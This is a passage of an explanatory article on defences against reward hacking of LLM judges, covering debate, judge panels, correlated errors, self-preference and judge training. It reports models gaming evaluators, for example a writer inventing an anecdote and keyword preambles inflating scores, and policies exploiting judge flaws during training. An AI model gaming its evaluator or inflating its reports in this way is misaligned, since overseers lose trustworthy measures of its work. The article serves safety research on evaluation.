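# Defences against a model exploiting its own evaluator: debate, panels of judges and training the judge

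## How a model comes to exploit its own judge

Developers of large language models often have one model grade another's work. The grading model, called a judge, reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict, which may be an accept or reject, a score out of ten, or a tick against each item on a list of criteria. Developers can use the verdict to choose which answer a user sees or to train the model that wrote the answer. The policy is the model that developers train, select from or revise to earn high scores. The judge and the policy may be the same model with different prompts.

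Developers use models as judges because most tasks have no answer key. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is right by comparing it with a known solution or running the code on test cases. A reward computed that way is a verifiable reward, and the independent check behind it is the ground truth. Nobody can write such a program to grade a summary of a long contract or a piece of medical advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. Fixed rules have gaps even in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers in one set of tests, typically because the policy had written them in an unexpected form. Most verifiable rewards also depend only on the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented working receives the full reward, as *Reward Hacking in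 the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### How a score puts pressure on a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each question, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a model judges the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two forms of RLAIF. In one, the judge labels which of two answers is better, and those labels are used to train a separate reward model. In the other, the judge assigns the reward directly. For open-ended questions, the judge usually scores answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)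 describes this approach as already widely deployed on high-stakes tasks.

Many of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which in effect grades on a curve. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, training reinforces that answer with a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets a weight of about 0.7. Accepting a wrong answer to a hard question, where genuine attempts mostly fail, therefore changes the model much more than accepting one to an easy question. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the difficulty of the questions. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on the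 hard questions alone, and in no pair on the easy ones.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Researchers use it as a low-compute stand-in for training, since a larger N widens the search for answers the judge rates highly, whether or not they are good.

Revision also leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes a draft, the judge comments on it or scores it, and the policy rewrites it, all within one conversation. The essay experiment in the next section has this form. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which an optimiser repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge strongly favoured certain keywords. The rewritten prompt made the model begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords,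 which raised the score but added nothing to the explanations.

Using a judge to improve a model's answers can also work as developers intend. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested all three uses on medical and scientific questions. Best-of-N raised the average score by 7.8 points with four answers to choose from and by 17.2 points with forty. One round of revision raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The final grader was itself a language model from the same family as one of the two judges, so some of the gain may come from preferences that the models share. Shared preferences are unlikely to explain all of it, because the judge from the other family produced the larger gains in revision.

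### Reward hacking, and why a shared model makes it worse

Reward hacking occurs when the judge's score rises while the true quality of the work stays flat or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang and colleagues describe how this usually happens. Early in training, high scores go with good work. Further optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare when the evaluator was built, and for these a high score no longer reliably indicates quality. The policy doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever earned reward.

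Systematic errors in a judge do much more damage than random ones. If a judge reliably accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, every such answer pulls training in the same direction. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so they largely average out. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random errors in up to 20% of the verdicts on programming tasks lowered the policy's performance by only about one point.

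A judge that uses the same model as the writer is likely to have this sort of error. If the model lacks a fact, it may write a false statement and, for the same reason, fail to notice the error when it grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this problem in clinical text, where a GPT-based judge may give a high score to GPT-written text containing errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise.

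Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture on a second, larger dataset. The paper also tested each model as a judge by marking the other models' answers against its own. Shared mistakes were therefore marked as correct, so each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies.

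### Measuring the damage

An invented example shows the measures the later experiments use. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers (190) and 90% of the wrong ones (720), so it accepts 910 in all. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would believe the policy was right 91% of the time.

The gap to the truth is 91 minus 20, or 71 percentage points. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 90%. Discrimination, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 95 minus 90, or 5 points. A perfect judge would score 100, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.

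Now suppose that before training the same judge had accepted only 40% of the policy's wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 20% | 20% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) | 40% | 90% |
| All answers accepted (pass rate) | 51% | 91% |
| Gap between pass rate and truth | 31 points | 71 points |
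| Discrimination | 55 points | 5 points |

Training has not made the policy any better at the task, but the judge now accepts many more of its wrong answers. The judge's verdict has also become nearly useless for selecting correct answers. Before training, 37% of accepted answers were correct (190 of 510). Afterwards, only 21% were (190 of 910), barely above the 20% expected from picking at random.

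Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap as a formula. If *a* is the share of correct answers, then

gap = (1 − *a*) × (false-positive rate) − *a* × (share of correct answers rejected).

In the example, the gap is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71. Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. It is at most 5 percentage points for a policy that is right 95% of the time, and at most 80 for one that is right 20% of the time. The gap can therefore be largest when the policy is still often wrong, which is also when a developer has most reason to train it.

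All of these measures need ground truth, so many experiments on judges use mathematics or code, where nobody would need a judge in practice. The researchers hide the answer key from the judge and use it for their own measurements. Several experiments also train a comparison policy directly on verifiable rewards, as an upper reference for what a judge with no errors might have achieved. For open-ended work, the best available substitute for ground truth is a stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's reward with the unanimous consensus of three frontier models from different families. Any gap shows disagreement with better judges, so this method would miss any error that all four models share.

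### Three defences and what they assume

One defence is to use a panel of judges, which combines the verdicts of several models by a vote, an average or a rule that all must accept, in the hope that an answer which fools one judge will not fool the rest. If three judges each accept 40% of wrong answers, all three will accept only 6.4% of them if their mistakes are independent, but still 40% if their mistakes are the same. The defence therefore depends on the judges erring on different answers, even when a policy is searching for answers that get past all of them. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured puts real panels somewhere between the two extremes.

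Another defence is debate, an idea that dates from 2018, in which a second model attacks the proposed answer, or two models argue opposite sides, before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set up the rewards so that one side's gain is the other's loss. If six of eight judge votes favour the writer, the writer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic then does best by pointing out flaws that the judge would have missed. This assumes that the critic can find the flaw, which is not guaranteed when writer and critic are the same model. It also assumes that the judge can tell a sound objection from an empty one more easily than it could find the flaw unaided. Where it can't, the critic can hack the judge in the writer's place, winning with spurious objections that lead the judge to reject correct answers.

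The remaining defence is to train the judge to reason before it scores, to reject tricks that have worked before, or to evaluate better in general. This assumes that what the judge learns carries over to answers no policy has written yet. It isn't settled which lessons do. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies showed severe reward hacking when they trained against judges that did not reason first. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were fooled by meaningless text far more often than judges that gave only a verdict. The difference in tasks may explain this. Huang's judges compared a short answer with a known solution, which takes little reasoning, and each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake.

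### Fixed tests and optimisation pressure

Counting how often each candidate judge correctly marks a fixed set of labelled answers doesn't show how the judge will perform during training, because those answers come from models that have not been optimised against it. Both columns of the table above describe the same judge. A fixed test before training would have given a false-positive rate of 40%, which would have been accurate for the answers in the test.

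Huang and colleagues observed a policy, the model being trained, exploiting its judge. They had fine-tuned a small model as the judge, to check mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, using the reference solution. On a fixed test, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge recognised from 0.49 to 0.62, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it worked less well as a source of reward than the original model. After about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply and diverged from the ratings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as an independent check, and the policy later collapsed. Even the best version of that policy, saved before the collapse, averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, against 57.3% with the untuned judge and 55.0% with rules alone.

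Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so exploitation depends on the product of the two rates. In a training step with 256 answers, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and passes 30% of the time earns about three rewards. A flaw that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7, so the policy should find it later, if at all. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of their 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest product in all 12, and the one with the highest false-positive rate in six. Lyu and colleagues also repeated Huang's comparison of the two judges. On hard questions, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (0.979 against 0.933 on a fixed test) in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run. A limitation is that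 they first had to plant the flaws in the policy's training data. Without this, their small policy produced them in 19 of about 175,000 answers, too rarely for training to reinforce them.

A judge's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. A judge that gives every answer the same mark provides no training signal, even if the mark is correct. When Zhang and colleagues had their stronger training judge score each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings they checked. Yet the policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons, apparently because the finer scale produced fewer ties.

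Plesner and colleagues trained policies on medical questions with a dozen different judges. Two of the judges had the same F1 score, 0.76, on a fixed test (F1 combines the share of a judge's acceptances that are right with the share of correct items it accepts). An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.34 on hard questions after training with the first judge, but only 0.08 after training with the second, below the 0.16 it had scored before any training. The second judge was the same model as the policy, but two smaller policies also fell below their starting scores when trained with it, so self-judging may not explain the failure. The cause remains unresolved, and the experiment included no dedicated test for reward hacking.

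The same experiments are the best evidence against dismissing fixed tests. The judge with the lowest F1, 0.54, was among the most damaging, and the smallest policy fell from 0.08 to 0.03 when optimised against it. A fixed test can therefore rule out a very poor judge. Among decent judges, cheap ones often did as well as expensive ones. Across medical, legal and financial questions, one inexpensive open model came within about one point of the best judge on average, at an estimated 1.2% of the cost of running the frontier reference models. To learn whether a decent judge will hold up, developers optimise a policy against it and check the results against ground truth.

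## One model as writer and judge of essays

Essays have no answer key, so human readers are needed to check whether a judge's scores have drifted from real quality. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) hired 23 readers for *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Their experiment was an early demonstration that a policy can exploit its judge within a conversation, without any training, and it suggested a defence that takes very little extra work.

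### Five rounds of revision

The experiment began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, assessed each essay against a rubric covering style, depth, detail and "conventions" (grammar and punctuation), then returned written advice and scores out of ten. Another copy, the writer, revised the essay using this feedback. The writer was the policy in this experiment. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original. Pan and colleagues ran the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

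Three of the hired readers scored each version on the same rubric. No reader got two versions from the same series of revisions. Another copy of the model, the "offline" judge, also scored the versions one at a time. It had the rubric but not the conversation, and the writer never received its scores.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the readers saw little improvement beyond the first round and gave the last versions lower scores. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising with both. The offline judge, which graded the essays outside the conversation that produced them, gave scores close to the readers'. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays roughly as people did, except when it graded them within that conversation.

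The paper's appendix includes a series of GPT-3.5 rewrites of an essay about a poorly attended practice of a school choral speaking team. The first rewrite mostly swapped words, so that an aching head became "a throbbing headache", and the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. The next added more adjectives and a closing moral about leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The writer then returned what looks like the same text, but the judge cut the detail score from 9 to 7, so its scores were noisy as well as inflated. In the GPT-4 example, the judge's feedback was to add more personal anecdotes. The writer added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who was apparently invented, and every score on the rubric went to 10.

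GPT-4 showed less of the effect. As the judge, it still scored essays too high, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

### Unequal histories

The finding that matters most for defence came from varying how much of the conversation the writer's and judge's prompts included. Each prompt contained either the last round or the last three, which gave four combinations. Each model produced a series for all 23 essays under each combination, or 92 series per model. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' scores was as follows.

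| | Judge sees one round | Judge sees three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer sees one round** | Clear gap | Not statistically significant |
| **Writer sees three rounds** | Not statistically significant | Larger gap |

The length of the history alone can't explain this pattern, because both unequal combinations contain more history than the top-left combination, where the gap was clear.

Pan and colleagues conjecture that the writer and judge, as two copies of one model reading nearly the same text, misread the rubric in the same way, so the judge rewards the writer's mistakes. The two prompts become more alike as the shared conversation grows, because the instructions that distinguish the roles come at the start and make up a smaller share of the text. The experiment didn't test this mechanism, but it does count against the simpler explanation that a judge gives a higher score to any essay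 that has followed its advice. In both unequal combinations, the judge could still see at least one earlier round, yet the gap shrank.

Each cell of the table is based on only 23 essays, so a gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Showing that unequal histories help would require comparing the cells directly. The paper draws its conclusion about shared history only for GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The writer and the judge were also always the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different judge would have been harder to exploit, although the conjecture about shared mistakes suggests that it would.

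The offline judge's scores never went back to the writer, so its agreement with the readers is only a result on a fixed test.

### What newer models show

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar studies use scientific papers. *Review Arcade* (2026) has models review papers, revises the papers repeatedly in response, and counts how many gain a higher score. This count can't show whether the papers improved or only became more appealing to the reviewers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review, and its model reviewers favoured revised papers and gave papers written by models higher scores than papers written by people. For the 15 matched pairs in which the reviewers most favoured the model's paper, human annotators preferred the human's paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model's in 33.3%. Those pairs are the extremes, where disagreement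 is most likely, so the figures don't describe the typical paper.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives figures from a system in commercial use for what appears to be the keyword-filled preamble described earlier. The new prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects.

More recent work has directly tested separating the writer from the judge, mostly by asking whether a model finds errors better in a fresh conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated whether the fixes were correct. In a new conversation, they rated a working fix above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to between 89% and 92% when they rated a fix in the conversation where they had written it, mainly because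 they gave broken fixes higher ratings. The effect mostly disappeared when the code came from another model.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that this happens because models often leave an error in their own output uncorrected, but correct the same error when it comes from an outside source. This "blind spot" was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompts some models to correct it, so those models have the knowledge but fail to apply it.

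Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found a smaller benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under several conditions. A fresh-session review reached an F1 score of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session reached 27.1%, a difference from the fresh review that was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper had claimed a clear win over the single review, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. The design may also understate the benefit, because the model had not made the planted errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found the largest effect on a model's own mistakes.

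Separation may also help by hiding who wrote the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate items labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the item. On research proposals rated out of ten, it raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. That 0.2-point shift is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' description of the effect of a plain statement of authorship as weak, by which they mean differences typically within half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues warn that a revision loop often supplies such a label by design. The prompt in Pan's loop presented the writer as a college student, so labelling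 can't account for the inflated essay scores there.

The case for giving the judge a clean context is decent but not overwhelming. This takes one extra call to the model with a short prompt, so a developer doesn't need much evidence to justify it.

### Does a model favour its own work?

The usual argument for using a different model as the judge is that models tend to favour their own output, which is called self-preference. Researchers disagree about how large this tendency is, partly because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

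Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from harmful self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check every answer. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. When exactly one of the two answers was right and a strong model chose its own, its own was usually the right one. In such pairs on the mathematics questions, when Qwen2.5-72B (an open model from Alibaba) chose its own answer, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one. The 86% matters more for reward hacking, since a policy is rewarded for wrong answers that its judge accepts.

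Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even the harmful part of self-preference mostly has another cause. A model that got a question wrong probably doesn't know the answer, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and replaced it with another model's wrong answer, keeping the opposing answer the same. If the judge voted for the replacement just as often, self-preference could not be the cause.

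In a rerun of four earlier studies, including Chen's, with 37,448 comparisons, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference stayed statistically significant. On average, the judge's uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. When comparing news summaries, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own. The remaining tenth of the effect is unevenly spread. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B was still 19 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was 23 points more likely. The two papers also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but with the new control the benefit was inconsistent, and in Qwen models the bias seemed to grow.

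Both papers mostly tested models from 2024 or before, and the newer evidence is split. In the part of their experiment without labels, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference among models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 after controlling for the quality of the work and the severity of each judge. Each item in that test was a set of 20 ready-made story ingredients that a model had picked from a list of 200. This design removes writing style as a confounder, but style may be the reason a judge prefers its own essays.

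*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prose and got the opposite result. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the writers made little difference. For comparison, doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places.

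Ansari's result conflicts less with Roytburg's than it appears to, because Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed the writer, while Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. If a model has its own standard for what a good medical answer contains, it will write answers that meet the standard and rank them highly for meeting it, even without a preference for its own work as such. Ansari's method would record this as self-preference, but Roytburg's might not. Whether the standard is a bad one is still unknown, because physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. For a developer worried about reward hacking, it hardly matters whether the model favours its own work or only its own standard, because in either case the judge won't challenge a standard it shares with the writer.

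Self-preference gives some support for using a different model as the judge, but less than the early reports implied. If most of the trouble comes from judges that can't answer the question themselves, replacing one with an unrelated model of equal ability will fix little. Chen and colleagues found that models which did better at a task also judged it better, and they advise testing a prospective judge on the task itself. A model from the writer's own family is a poor choice. Ansari and colleagues measured a preference of 1.27 places for answers from the judge's own family (a figure that includes its own answers), and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured any model that functioned much like themselves. Even an unrelated judge offers limited protection. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built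 them.

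## Panels of judges and the problem of shared errors

One unrelated judge offers limited protection, so developers sometimes use a panel. How much a panel helps depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on how often the judges are wrong about the same answers.

### What each combining rule costs

Before training, the judge in the earlier example accepted 40% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. Three judges with these error rates would perform as follows.

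| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| All three must accept, independent errors | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 40% | 5% |

A majority vote helps mainly by rejecting fewer correct answers, and it barely reduces the share of wrong answers accepted. Once each judge accepts more than half of the wrong answers, a majority accepts more of them than a single judge would. If a policy can get 90% of its wrong answers past each judge, and the judges err independently, a majority of three will accept 97%. Both the benefit and the harm follow from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Adding independent voters makes a majority more reliable if each voter is usually right, and less reliable if each is usually wrong.

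Requiring every judge to accept would still stop 27% of the wrong answers in that case, but this rule rejects more correct answers as the panel grows. It would reject 23% of them with five judges and 37% with nine. Those rejections matter in training because the policy may write only one correct answer in a group on a hard question, and it would receive no reward for that answer if the panel rejected it.

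Judges that give scores need a different rule, usually an average. Suppose five judges each give a sound answer 3 points. A flawed answer gets 2 points from four of them and 9 from the fifth, which it has fooled. The flawed answer scores higher on the average, 3.4 to 3. The sound answer scores higher if the lowest score is used instead, 3 to 2. It also scores higher if half the variance is subtracted from the average as a penalty for disagreement, which lowers the flawed answer to −0.5 and leaves the sound one at 3. These cautious rules also mark down a good answer whenever one judge is wrongly harsh, and they don't help if the flawed answer fools all five judges.

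### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared these three scoring rules under optimisation pressure. The judges formed an ensemble, which is a group of reward models, each trained on labelled pairs of answers to output a single score.

The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data and differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. The researchers then optimised a policy against the ensemble, either by best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per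 question or by reinforcement learning.

In best-of-N, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. Coste and colleagues saw no reward hacking under the two cautious rules, but the true score eventually fell under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

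This set-up favoured ensembles. One model supplied both the labels and the final grade, so any consistent quirk in the labels counted as true quality. The experiment could detect only the errors that the small models made in learning from the labels, and those are more likely to differ between ensemble members.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and came to a less favourable conclusion. They trained five copies of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16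 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

An ensemble can make use of that disagreement. When a bigger reward model scored the summaries, those selected by one of the largest reward models beat those of the unoptimised policy 85.3% of the time. Using five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and using five fine-tuned from different copies raised it to 90%. Averaging the five scores worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

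The ensembles did not prevent some hacks, because every member rewarded them. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and removed the numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the answers the reward models were trained on that all of the models erred in the same direction.

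Adding members to an ensemble can't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy then converges on whatever the members' average reward favours, including the bias. Adding members that are nearly copies of each other doesn't help much either. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models. Using one model saves money, but the result also suggests that the three separate models' scores were not very independent.

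Shared errors also affect measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their policies with a larger reward model that had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. When they also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen that data, they found more reward hacking than the larger reward model had shown.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Judges from different companies still appear to share many of their errors, although they should differ more than five copies of T5 do. On a set of questions that 349 models had answered, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Among the 71 models in the comparison described earlier, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that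 both got wrong, so a panel containing both would almost always have counted the same wrong answer twice on those questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority counted as the truth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

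effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges can't raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. Two other datasets of the same kind gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes, and a test of choosing the better of two answers gave 2.0.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Its best member was right on 71.8%, and nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave those methods the correct answers.

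Comparing a panel with its best member is somewhat unfair, because a developer needs ground truth to know which member that is. The average member was right about 67.5% of the time, so using the panel instead of a randomly chosen judge would have gained 4.5 points on average. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity probably isn't the main cause, since the same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators.

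In the three-judge example, a correlation of 0.39 would arise if the judges shared a single verdict on 39% of wrong answers and decided independently on the rest. A panel that must be unanimous to accept an answer would then accept about 20% of wrong answers, which is half as many as one judge would accept but three times the 6.4% expected if the judges were fully independent.

Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2% on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their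 errors had been independent.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of mathematics, science and general reasoning, with 64,824 verdicts for each configuration. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five models, the best scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points that is within the margin of error, and the worst scored 88.82%. The result is limited because the top five all came from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, so every jury contained at least two models from the same family. The judges also saw the reference answer, which leaves less room for errors caused by not knowing the answer.

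None of these tests had a policy searching for answers that fool the whole panel, unlike the school mathematics experiment in the next section.

### When judges discuss their verdicts

Panel members can also read one another's reasoning before settling on a verdict. Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. Every group did worse than its strongest member working alone. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, while one copy alone scored 87.81%. The best group of different models scored 84.52%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident judge that is wrong can persuade a correct one to change its verdict.

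Yang and colleagues found large gains when a weak judge talked to a strong one, up to 32 points for the smallest Qwen3 model. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from misread verdicts in the first round.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion worsens four known biases: favouring an answer because of its position, favouring longer answers, following a stated majority opinion, and changing the verdict when told to reason first. For each bias, they altered the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

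In one arrangement, a second model challenged the judge's verdict for three rounds. Consistency dropped after the first round for all four biases and did not recover. When DeepSeek-V3 discussed its verdicts with another copy of itself, the share that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 82% to 72%. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but it may instead make verdicts less stable in general. The prompt encouraged the challenger to disagree, and a judge that changes its verdicts at random would also score as less consistent.

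In another setup, a "meta-judge" read the verdicts of several judges and either chose one or wrote its own. Its consistency was usually within two points of a single judge's. Larger pools reduced position bias. With four judges in the pool and GPT-4o-mini as the meta-judge writing its own verdict, consistency on one dataset rose from 79% to 85%.

Ma and colleagues then added a model that they had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. It was useful as the challenger. GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped was 79% alone, 65% after three rounds with another copy of itself, and 83% after three rounds with the modified model. Adding the modified model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge did not favour its verdicts over the others. A panel may therefore benefit little from including a sounder judge.

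### Rewarding judges for predicting one another

The panels described so far take each judge's verdict as given. Peer scoring instead rewards a judge for how well its report predicts the other judges' reports, so it requires no ground truth. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out when this can discipline AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rewards so that self-interested agents do what the designer wants.

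In their smallest example, retold here with judges, two judges examine an answer that has an even chance of being correct. If it is correct, both get a good impression. If it is wrong, one of them, chosen at random, gets a good impression and the other gets a bad one. Both judges prefer to accept the answer whether or not it is correct. The designer wants both to accept if both impressions are good, and both to reject otherwise.

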